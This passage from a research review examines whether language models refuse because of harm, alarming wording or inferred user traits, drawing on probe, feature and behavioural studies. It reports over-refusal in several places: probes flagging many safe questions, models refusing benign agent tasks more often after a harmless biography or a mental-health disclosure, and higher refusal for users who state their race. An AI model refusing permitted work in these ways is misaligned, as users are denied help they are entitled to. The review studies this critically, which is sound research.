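Kwon's other check, on XSTest, is more informative because its safe and unsafe questions often share the same alarming word. The probe separated unsafe questions from safe ones with an AUC of 0.79, and only 12% of the safe questions scored above 0.5. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions. The results of a second probe, which Kwon trained on harmful prompts from two collections, resolve the apparent contradiction between the two papers.

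| Training data for harmful prompts | Mean score, unsafe questions | Mean score, safe questions | AUC | Safe questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 12% |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 64% |

The added training data raised the average scores of both safe and unsafe questions by 0.40. The AUC barely changed, so the second probe separates the two groups about as well as the first, but far more safe questions now exceed the cut-off. Its false-alarm rate of 64% falls within Wang, Wei and colleagues' range, so much of the apparent conflict may come from where the cut-off lies. The first probe must also have missed many unsafe questions, because their average score was just under 0.5, and this makes its low false-alarm rate less impressive.

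### Whether probes detect more than the wording

An AUC of 0.79 could still come from wording, since safe and unsafe questions that share an alarming word differ in their other words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes on four base models, which had not yet had chat training, with classifiers given only the text. He tested each probe on types of XSTest question missing from its training data. The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. The activations evidently contain information about harm that a simple analysis of the text misses.

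The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. In one model, the difference was too small to separate the two with confidence. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but at most 3% of Alpaca's. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) reports a similar weakness in probes of three chat models, which caught most plainly harmful prompts but could also flag harmless ones on related topics.

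A harder test pairs each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 such pairs, for example matching someone who wants to deploy a malicious program with someone analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, much as Kwon did, and set each cut-off to catch about 95% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. In five models, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions, but 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the main set of 70 pairs.

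So a probe can pass XSTest and still score a harmless request as harmful because its topic is dangerous. Even so, these probes scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs. Text-only classifiers trained on the same data did so in 59% and 70%. The topic strongly affects a probe's score. What the user wants done with the topic affects it less, but still more than vocabulary alone would explain.

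Probes trained on the pairs themselves did much better, with AUCs of at least 0.98. But text classifiers trained on the pairs reached about 0.95, so even carefully matched requests contain clues in their wording that help distinguish them. Neither Schwarz nor Tsatsos measured refusals, and a model may well use information that their probes missed.

### Models that understand the request and answer differently

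Researchers can ask a model what a request is for instead of using a probe. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 high-risk aims in four versions each, varying whether the wording was abstract or more specific and whether it named the risk. Each of 25 models saw every prompt twice, first to state the action, object and goal behind the request, and then to reply to it. The main comparisons use only pairs of versions where the model identified the aim in both.

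With the aim held fixed in this way, refusal was 17.5 percentage points lower for the more specific wording (95% confidence interval 7 to 31 points). The difference came from the form of the request rather than from alarming words, and it appeared even though the model could identify what the user wanted. If the harm view means that a model refuses whenever it recognises a harmful aim, it does not predict this result.

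Naming the risk explicitly is closer to adding an alarming word, so the vocabulary view predicts more refusal. Refusal was instead 10 points lower on average, with a confidence interval from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 5. The lack of a rise may be due to the prompts, which Wang, Liang and colleagues made safe to publish by phrasing them as abstract requests to assess a risky aim, without any practical detail. Naming the risk in such a prompt may make the model more likely to treat it as a request for an assessment. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary requests that contain words like "bomb".

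The first pass shows that the model can identify the aim when asked, but it may not work out the same aim before deciding whether to refuse in an ordinary reply. The difference in refusal also shrank to 6 points and was no longer statistically clear when Wang, Liang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model had recovered every part of the aim.

Models also varied widely around this average. Refusal fell by 70 points in Gemma and 28 in the Qwen models, but by only 6 in the DeepSeek and GLM models, and it hardly changed in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. How much refusal depends on wording apparently varies with how developers build and train a model, so the dependence isn't inevitable.

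### How much of refusal each cause explains

In the two models that Kwon tested, harm explains most refusals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harm raised refusal by 92 points among plainly worded prompts and by 41 among alarmingly worded ones. Alarming wording raised refusal of harmless prompts by at most 51 points and had no visible effect on harmful ones. In SmolLM2, harm raised refusal by 54 points among alarmingly worded prompts. Both models are very small, and the experiment used one collection of harmful prompts, so these figures may not be typical of larger systems.

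Alarming words affect refusal most clearly when a request is harmless but resembles harmful ones, or is only mildly harmful. In these cases, a single word can change whether the model refuses. Models usually refuse an obviously harmful request with or without an alarming word, and they usually answer an everyday question. This fits both Kwon's results and the word swaps in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which changed refusal much less than harm did in Kwon's experiment.

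The effect Kwon saw on XSTest has nearly disappeared in current commercial models. Jordan's six models refused at most 2.8% of the safe questions in XSTest. Their refusals of harmless requests in newer collections could come from a mistaken judgement of harm. Nobody appears to have run the two-by-two experiment on these models. An informative version would need the same requests in alarming and plain wording, chosen so that the model refuses about half of them.

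## Whether probes and features for user traits read the user or the wording

Probes for user traits are even more likely than probes for harm to pick up wording, because people reveal who they are largely through the words they use. Someone who mentions homework is probably young, and a probe can learn that from the word "homework" alone. The probe can therefore score high even if the model has no internal representation of the user.

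The best-known probes for user traits come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, in which Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2024) aimed to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They probed Llama-2-Chat-13B for four traits: age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (female or male), education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper).

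Few real conversations come with such labels, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given trait, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. Role-played users can evidently be quite unlike real ones, since conversations generated for a non-binary category confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The researchers dropped the category partly for this reason.

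They trained two kinds of linear probe. For the *reading probes*, they added an unfinished sentence after the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations that followed it. These probes identified the traits correctly 94% to 98% of the time. For the *control probes*, which they used for steering, they took activations from the end of the user's message, with no added sentence. These probes were correct 91% to 96% of the time.

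The control probes matter more for refusal because only they test whether the model holds information about the user without being prompted to infer it. The reading probes rely on an added, unfinished sentence that prompts the model to infer this information, and a user who asks about fasting doesn't add such a sentence.

### A world model or a word model

In their lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether such probes reveal "a world model or a word model". In one of their examples, a chat in Portuguese, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to a feminine adjective. ChatGPT may have updated a picture of the user, or the word "dress" may simply have made feminine endings more likely.

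To separate these possibilities, they kept the word that suggested wealth and changed whom it described. In one sentence, the user says, "I have a Rolls-Royce". In the other, George has told the user that a friend of George's has one. A probe that responded only to words would predict the same wealth from both sentences, while a probe that detected a picture of the user should respond much more to the user's own car. They repeated the comparison with brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce, and added a version in which the car belongs to the user's father, whose wealth is some evidence about the user's.

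Viégas and Wattenberg took the results as support for a user model. The design is good because no list of expensive words could distinguish the owners. But it covers only one trait and one type of possession. The sentence about George is also longer and has more words around the brand, which might weaken a probe's response for reasons unrelated to ownership.

### How much wording alone predicts

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the 2024 probes' accuracy the text could account for. Garg trained a classifier on the role-played conversations without using a language model. Its only inputs were the frequencies of words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes.

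| Trait | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone, new writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval of the wording score, and every control probe scores below the wording score. The classifier did about as well with the user's messages alone (91% to 98%), so the clues are in the role-played users' messages rather than the chatbot's replies.

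Garg proposes judging every probe against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a predictor reaches from the wording alone, without the model's activations. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a normalised score gives the share of it that the probe recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means that the probe did no better than the wording, and 1 means that it recovered everything the wording missed. For gender, with a ceiling of 1, the calculation is:

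(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Garg gives 0.27, from unrounded figures. Small errors would change either number a lot, because the headroom is small. The confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the normalised score could be anywhere from 0.45 down to 0. The ceiling is also assumed, because nobody can measure it for these conversations. A lower ceiling would raise the score, and a better text classifier would lower it. Garg therefore prefers to compare the raw scores for these four traits.

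The same method supports some other well-known probes. One set, from work on whether models represent truth, was trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested on whether Spanish–English translations were correct. The probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier trained on the same statements scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The normalised score is 0.94. Wording that reveals the answer for numbers doesn't help with translations, so the probes must rely on something else.

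GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to display each trait, so the text would reveal the trait whether or not Llama 2 also had a detailed picture of its user. Garg therefore concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish a user model, but does not rule one out.

A probe and a text classifier can also get similar scores while using different information. Suppose the classifier gets 8 conversations out of 100 wrong and the probe gets 6 wrong. If the probe is right about all 8 that the classifier missed, the activations contain information that the word counts do not. Researchers can check for this by training one predictor on the wording and activations together and comparing it with a predictor trained on the wording alone. Garg ran that check on other models, including one that plays the board game Othello, but not on user traits.

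The last column of the table shows the classifier's accuracy when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of what the classifier had learned was GPT-3.5's way of playing a role. The published probes were trained on conversations from both models, so their scores don't show whether their accuracy would have fallen as far in the same test.

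A probe score is informative only when there is headroom, meaning that the messages support an inference a word counter would miss. A study of vulnerable users could lack headroom for two reasons. If all the users with an eating disorder say so, as in version (c) of the fasting question, a word counter can identify them as well as any reader could. If the hints are too faint for anyone to tell who has a disorder, no reader can do better than the word counter. Version (d) needs hints that are clear enough to identify these users but that a word counter would miss.

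### Causal mediation

A text classifier can predict a trait without affecting the model. If changing the representation that a probe finds also changes the model's replies, the probe has found more than a correlation. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in several open-weight models with *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is what the user reveals, the intermediate step is the model's representation of the user, and the outcome is the reply.

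The *total effect* is the change in the reply when the user reveals a trait. The *indirect effect* is the change in the reply when researchers leave the text the same and set only the representation to what it would be if the user had revealed the trait.

Suppose a model recommends restaurants costing $40 a head on average. When the user mentions being wealthy, the average rises to $100, a total effect of $60. When researchers keep the original text and shift only the model's representation of the user, the average rises from $40 to $88, an indirect effect of $48. So 80% of the change passes through the representation. The other $12 might come from the word "wealthy" affecting the reply by some other route.

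Chen and colleagues tested separately how the user's words affect the model's representation of the user and how that representation affects the reply. For the first, they used probes and deleted single words from the user's messages to see how much each deletion changed a probe's prediction. For the second, they shifted the activations along the direction given by a probe's weights and compared the answers to 120 requests. They report that, in every model they tested, these shifts had the same causal effects on the output as stating the trait in the prompt. Raising the inferred socioeconomic status step by step also raised the prices of the items a model suggested.

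Some of the effects were unwelcome. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg's lecture, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. When the user's inferred status was "middle", the chatbot mentioned airlines with direct or connecting flights. After the researchers changed the status to "low", it said there were no direct flights.

The edit changed the reply without changing a word of the request, which is strong evidence against the worry about wording. It is less clear what the direction represents. A general direction for luxury would also raise the prices of suggested items, even if it had nothing to do with the user. One test would be to apply the same edit and ask for a present for somebody else. If the prices rose just as much, the direction would probably represent wealth as a topic rather than the user's wealth.

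In the follow-up, probes trained only on synthetic conversations also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy, so they had learned more than the habits of two role-playing models. But Reddit comments contain many verbal clues to gender, and without a text-only baseline for this test, we can't tell how much the activations added.

All of these outcomes are recommendations or factual answers. The closest equivalent for refusal is Holmov and colleagues' steering of inferred intent, which concerned hostility rather than any of the four traits here.

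### Indirect cues

A probe that learns from one kind of wording and works on another is also harder to explain as a word counter. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) built such probes for four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They trained the probes on prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class outright, then applied them unchanged to prompts in which users mentioned only a name, a job or a possession.

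They also tried to stop the probes from matching single words. Each of the 2,500 disclosures mentions another person with different traits, as when a poor user has a rich neighbour. The word "rich" is then weak evidence about the user unless the probe can tell whose wealth it describes. A classifier that counts word pairs could still identify the user's trait by learning that "I'm poor" matters and "is rich" does not. They also translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages to make the probes less dependent on English phrasing.

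The probes transferred well to names and also worked on jobs. In Magistral, the largest of the models, the gender probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989. In the three larger models, the probe's gender reading for a user's job correlated with the share of women in that occupation in the United States, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. The correlation between the class reading and hourly wages was 0.40 to 0.70.

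Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes with a survey in which Americans rated cars, sports, foods and other items as more masculine or feminine, Black or White, rich or poor. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probes ordered about 80% of item pairs the same way people did on gender and race, and 68% on class. Agreement on the class associations of music and clothing was just above 50%, close to chance.

A word counter trained only on explicit disclosures would have no basis for associating "plumber" with men, so it should score close to chance on these prompts, though the researchers did not calculate this baseline. The remaining objection is that the probe might be detecting the feminine associations that "nanny" has wherever it appears, in which case it would respond similarly to a user whose sister is a nanny.

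The researchers tested whether the probes read the user or the wording for some implied traits. In one prompt, a pregnant user describes a poor Black man who gave up his seat at a bus stop, and the probes remained accurate on such cases. The researchers report no comparable test for jobs and names, where the prompts always describe the user. The car experiment is the closest to one.

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found that models infer demographic traits from stereotypical signals, and that for a number of groups the inference persists even after the user explicitly identifies with a different group. This counts against the crudest kind of word-matching, in which a model simply copies the latest statement about the user. It doesn't prove that the model has a coherent picture of the person, because a model that added up the associations of all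 the words in the conversation might behave the same way.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that GPT-5 treats stated and implied traits differently. When users stated their gender and asked which of two jobs would suit them, it declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. When the researchers replaced that statement with the user's favourite sport, placed in the system prompt as a stored memory, GPT-5 answered. With sports associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time.

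In this case the explicit wording led the model to decline, while the implied trait seems to have affected the answer without preventing one. The two conditions are not perfectly matched, because "as a man" makes gender part of the question and a stored sport does not. Still, a model's internal picture of the user may shape what it says, while refusal may depend on what the user states openly.

### Stated traits and natural conversation

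Real users seldom state their traits. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, which presents a method for compressing a model's beliefs about its user into a short vector, also compares stated traits with natural conversation. Holmov and colleagues made 15,000 artificial prompts by placing a greeting and a cue about the user before ordinary Alpaca tasks. They trained one set of probes on these prompts and another on natural conversations, using the model's own answers about the user as labels for the second set. They then tested both sets on both kinds of text.

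The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally. A class's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the probe finds with how often the probe is right when it predicts that class.

| Model | Explicit probes, explicit cues | Explicit probes, natural conversation | Natural probes, explicit cues | Natural probes, natural conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
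| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Probes trained on explicit cues were nearly perfect on explicit cues and poor on natural conversation. Probes trained on natural conversation scored lower at first, but their scores dropped much less when the setting changed, and in Llama they didn't drop at all. A vulnerability probe trained on users who say "I have an eating disorder" could therefore score 0.99 and still miss the user in version (d), even if the model had detected the hints.

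Some of the drop may come from the labels. Labels for the artificial prompts come from the stated cue, while those for the natural conversations come from the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, which may differ from what it infers at other times. The 0.70 also lacks a baseline. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors but not with a text classifier, and the adversarial prompts in their data probably differ from ordinary conversations in many obvious words.

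Explicit probes transferred well to names and jobs but fail here, which a difference in measures could partly explain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored names with AUC, which depends only on whether a probe ranks users in the right order. Macro-F1 also depends on the probe's boundary between classes, which can be in the wrong place in a new setting.

*What gives you away*, a post describing a replication of the 2024 probes, includes a message with no clue to gender that the probe classified as male with a probability of 0.94. Adding "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and adding "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. In log-odds, the scale on which the probe adds up evidence, the neutral message scored 2.75, the "dad" version 5.5 and the "mum" version 0. Both phrases shifted the log-odds by the same amount, but the probe would not have classified the mother as a woman.

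Defaults like this seem to be common. Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of all their user vectors and got a user who was male, European, middle-income, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, although only the good intentions had high confidence. This default may depend heavily on the conversations they used. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found a different default in a small Llama model, where nearly every user came out as a child whatever their actual age group. A commenter on that work warned that the probe might be detecting the topic and the question used to elicit the trait.

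If a model represents users as calm by default, a distress probe's score could shift clearly when somebody sounds desperate, yet its output label could still be "neutral". The size of the shift would then be more informative than the label.

### Beliefs that show in behaviour

Probes are normally trained to predict the user's actual trait, but a model's replies depend on what it has inferred about the user, which can be wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore work with *revealed beliefs*. They add a request to the end of a conversation whose answer depends on the trait, and have another model judge what the reply assumes. For example, if the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

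Their decoders are language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. The training data separate the text that indicates the trait from the text whose activations the decoder receives. For example, the system prompt might say that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder receives activations only from the calorie question, whose words reveal almost nothing about the user's exercise habits. Any information about exercise must therefore have reached those activations from earlier in the prompt. But some system prompts state the trait outright, so the model could have carried forward those words rather than an inference about the user.

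Results were weaker on real conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched users' self-reported gender 61% of the time and the model's belief about their gender, as revealed by its behaviour, 73% of the time. It also predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender did. We would expect this pattern if the decoder picks up the model's mistakes about its users as well as its correct guesses. The 73% figure leaves out the harder cases because it covers only conversations in which two different follow-up requests revealed the same belief.

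Revealed beliefs are difficult to measure. When the researchers asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, regardless of the conversation. They found follow-up requests that avoided heavy bias only for gender, and only in the smaller of their two models. Direct questions were also unreliable. In the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, they produced the right gender at most 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the decoder.

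Choi and colleagues also showed that a decoder can read user traits well without identifying what causes the model's behaviour. They compared a decoder that took activations from a single middle layer with one that took them from every layer, and the two read traits about equally well. The researchers then edited the model's activations to change the trait each decoder reported. The model's behaviour generally changed to match when they used the every-layer decoder, but largely did not when they used the single-layer one.

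Choi and colleagues illustrate why a model's inferences about its user matter with the example of a model that infers its user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The tests they report in detail cover traits such as gender, age group, country, religion and occupation, so they don't show that the decoders can detect when a user is in distress.

### Features for user traits

Sparse autoencoders might seem to avoid these problems, because researchers don't have to supply examples of each trait. The autoencoder learns its features by minimising a quantity that has nothing to do with users. In one common version, which *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes, it is:

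loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute feature values)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This training doesn't name features, so a feature's label is still a guess based on the texts that activate it most. If a feature's strongest examples are all posts by unhappy teenagers, a researcher might label it "young user in distress". But the feature could respond to school vocabulary, sad words, first-person confessions or slang, and it could be just as active when an adult quotes a teenager's diary. The same doubt applied to the harm feature that was active on the word "bomb".

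Labels can also overstate how reliably a feature responds. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to those that had activated a feature, and found that many features that seemed interpretable often stayed inactive on them. An inactive "distress" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not detected distress.

Features are not fully reproducible either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features in a large dictionary appeared in both runs. A feature for vulnerable users found in one dictionary might be missing from another, or split into several narrower features. Researchers would need to find it in more than one dictionary before treating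 it as part of the model.

The published examples of features for user traits are closely tied to particular words. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses SAE features to infer a user's gender. A language model selects the features from their descriptions, with instructions to keep only those with strong and explicit links to gender, such as pronouns, typical names and titles. A feature that responds to "Mrs" would pass this filter, even if the user were writing about a neighbour. The filter makes sense for guessing gender, but it favours features that detect words over features that represent the user.

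In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a related system that reduces a model's activations to a short list of active concepts, then uses that list to answer questions. They report that it can reveal what a model has inferred about its user. Because the system is trained to predict the model's behaviour, its concepts are more closely connected to behaviour than ordinary SAE features are, but a concept that predicts behaviour may still represent a word rather than a trait of the user.

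No published SAE feature appears to both represent a user's youth, illness or distress and change refusal when researchers turn it up or down. The features known to affect refusal represent kinds of harm or the act of refusing, while those known to track users represent traits such as gender.

The closest work is *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, which divides the user's persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and splits each into narrower categories. It finds that models encode these personas as subspaces of a few directions each, which are larger structures than single features, and links them to refusal. A linear probe learns a single direction, so it would capture only part of a subspace.

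Emotion is the closest of the four categories to vulnerability. An effect of inferred emotion on refusal would be relevant to users in distress. But a user can be sad or angry without being at particular risk, and someone with anorexia who asks about fasting may sound calm.

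## Whether signs of vulnerability change what models refuse

Most evidence on whether models refuse vulnerable users more often is behavioural. Researchers send the same request with and without some sign of vulnerability and compare the replies. Yildirim (2026) did this in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* with eight models working as agents, which can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

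The 176 tasks came from AgentHarm, the collection that Lasnier and colleagues used in their work on trust, which also has benign counterparts of its harmful tasks. Yildirim ran every task under three conditions:

- the task alone;
- the task after a short biography, in which the user mentions working as a project coordinator and enjoying books, films and occasional travel;
- the task after the same biography with one more sentence, "I have a mental health condition."

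Another model then checked each run for a refusal at any step. The table shows how often the three Claude models refused the benign tasks.

| Model | Task alone | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Refusal rose at each step, but more than half of the rise in Opus 4.5 (10.2 of 18.2 points) and Haiku 4.5 (8.5 of 13.1 points) came from the biography, which contains no health information. Both effects remained statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for testing eight models, but the further rise after the disclosure did not. In Opus 4.5, that further rise was 8.0 points and was significant only before the correction (p = 0.013, corrected value 0.10). In the five models from other developers, the disclosure changed refusal of benign tasks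 by about one point at most.

The results are good evidence that personal information can make some models refuse more, but much weaker evidence that vulnerability does. Without the biography-only condition, the whole 18.2-point difference in Opus 4.5 would have looked like a response to mental illness. Neither alarming words nor a picture of a vulnerable user explains why a model would refuse a user described as a project coordinator who likes films. Yildirim suggests that a biography may change how much weight the model gives to the instructions that follow it.

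The harmful tasks gave a similar result. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of them with no biography, 56.8% with a biography and 61.9% with the disclosure. Again, only the increase from adding the biography remained statistically significant after correction.

Even if the disclosure does raise refusal of benign tasks, the extra refusals don't seem to protect anyone, because a mental health condition doesn't make an ordinary office task dangerous. Opus 4.5's average score for completing the benign tasks fell from 59.5% with no biography to 44.6% with the disclosure, so users who mentioned a condition got less done.

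### Why a disclosure fits several explanations

If the extra 8.0 points in Opus 4.5 are real, the words "mental health" may themselves trigger refusal, provided they appeared in safety training mostly alongside crises and self-harm. The model may also have inferred that the user is vulnerable and become more careful. Both explanations predict more refusal, because the sentence describing the user also contains those words.

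The refusals might instead result from the model representing the user as hostile rather than vulnerable. Yildirim chose mental health partly because many people wrongly regard those with mental illness as dangerous, and earlier studies had found that language models reproduce this stigma. Yildirim's fourth possible explanation is that a separate safety layer reacts to keywords, regardless of how the chat model represents the user.

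Version (c) of the fasting question has the same problem, and naming a different condition doesn't solve it. For three of the models, Yildirim replaced the disclosure with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability". None of the disclosures had a statistically clear effect on refusal beyond that of the biography. In GPT-5.2, the chronic condition lowered refusal of benign tasks by 6.2 points, but this too may be chance. The comparison left out Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, where the original effect was largest.

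Even a clear difference between the conditions would have been ambiguous, because replacing "mental" with "chronic" changes both the word and the kind of person described. A model that reacts to the word "mental" would behave the same as one that treats mental illness as a greater risk.

Implicit signals are more informative than explicit ones because they can suggest that a user is vulnerable without naming a condition. A model that becomes more protective after such a signal has probably inferred something about the person. Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to detect the signal or detected it without changing its response.

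### Eating disorders that users only hint at

In *Safer for Whom?*, the study that supplied the hints for version (d), Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 97 questions posted on an online forum for people with eating disorders. Many questions contained the community's jargon, such as an abbreviation for a target weight, but the researchers added no statement of a diagnosis to them. They sent each question alone and with 16 short biographies written like social media profiles. Each biography gave two of three attributes (race, gender and body mass index, or BMI), and 70% also disclosed an eating disorder.

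A judge model rated every reply for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms. Low risk earned two points, medium risk one and high risk none:

safety score = total points / 14

A reply with low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would score 11/14, or 79%. Moving one category up or down one risk level changes the score by about seven percentage points.

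Adding a biography raised the average score by six to eight points, or roughly one such step per reply. High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. Without a biography, the models did worst at avoiding generalised health advice and encouragement of disordered behaviour. They gave conventional weight-loss advice, which might suit most people, to someone whose question contained signs of an eating disorder.

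Wang and colleagues conclude that models often fail to act on implied vulnerability. The low scores support this, but the study didn't test the questions without the hints, so it can't show whether the hints made the replies any safer. The scores may also be somewhat generous, because in a sample of replies that a clinician also rated, the judge model rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%.

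An explicit disclosure raised safety by 10 to 14 points. Since 70% of the biographies contained one, disclosures alone would raise the average for all biographies by about 7 to 10 points, enough to account for the whole gain. Biographies without a disclosure therefore probably added little. Yildirim, by contrast, found that an ordinary biography had the larger effect.

With the disclosure, scores fell in the category for narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders, because the models became more cautious about advice without correcting misconceptions in the question. Scores rose in the other categories, but as with any disclosure, the models could have been responding to the user's vulnerability or to alarming words, since the biographies that disclosed a disorder also contained words such as "relapsing".

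BMI gives a better test because the biographies that mentioned it all gave a current figure and a goal, and those for low-BMI and high-BMI users differed mainly in the numbers. Gemma's and GLM's replies to low-BMI users were about 15 points safer than their replies to high-BMI users, and Qwen's were 25 points safer. A reaction to alarming words can't easily explain these gaps. Another model wrote the biographies, so other wording may have varied too, but such large gaps in all three models suggest that they adjusted their replies to the user's body.

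It is less certain whether the models inferred an eating disorder. Losing weight is physically dangerous for someone who is already very thin, so they may have responded to low weight alone. If they did infer a disorder, they relied on a poor sign of it, because people with a high BMI can have eating disorders too. The models also gave slightly safer replies to women than to men, and to White users than to Black or Asian users. Wang and colleagues point out that this matches the stereotype of eating disorders as an illness of thin White women. A model that relies on a picture of the user can therefore protect some vulnerable people less than others.

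None of these differences would have appeared in a count of refusals, because the models flatly declined only 0.04% of the time, or about two replies in nearly 5,000. Whatever they detected about the user showed in their advice.

### Ordinary facts about a user's circumstances

Kempermann and colleagues also studied advice rather than refusal. The answers that received low ratings for highly vulnerable users, described earlier, were to questions that contained no personal details. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore tested whether models would give better answers if users included some.

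The researchers added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to the question, such as the user's income or credit card debt. For highly vulnerable users, a judge model that knew the full profile then rated the advice almost 4 out of 7, up from 3. A judge that did not know the user still rated the advice about a point higher than the judge that did. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention, made no significant difference. The two selections shared on average 4.5 of the five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

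An income of $35,000 is not an alarming phrase, so the improvement suggests that models can use information about a person. This is only modest evidence of an internal picture of the user, however, because mentioning a debt while asking for financial advice also changes the question. Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the judge had all 14 facts in the profile, while the models had at most five.

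### Identities that users state or imply

Studies of race and nationality, although neither is a vulnerability, allow a direct comparison between a trait the user states and one the user implies. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open-weight models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for one-sentence responses. Each unfinished sentence stayed the same across six versions of the prompt. In three, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, he gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

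One model, from the Qwen family, never refused, so the refusal results come only from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White, although the two prompts differed by only one word. The gap almost disappeared when the user wrote in African American Vernacular English and did not state his race. For 706 of the sentences, Gemma responded normally to some versions and refused others.

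Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. Nearly all the rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user did not get what he asked for. But a confused model might also ask for the rest of an unfinished sentence, even with no concern about safety.

The breakdown of the 1,705 evasions also suggests that race explains only part of the effect. Gemma evaded 28% of the prompts (630) from the user who said he was Black, compared with 4% (95) for the plain instruction in standard English. The other dialects account for 132 evasions, which leaves 848 for the users who said they were White or Singaporean, or about 19% of their prompts. Stating any identity, or perhaps just writing the longer introduction that went with it, therefore raised the rate several times over. Many of the 706 mixed cases may reflect this increase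 rather than a difference between races. Yildirim's biographies had a similar effect.

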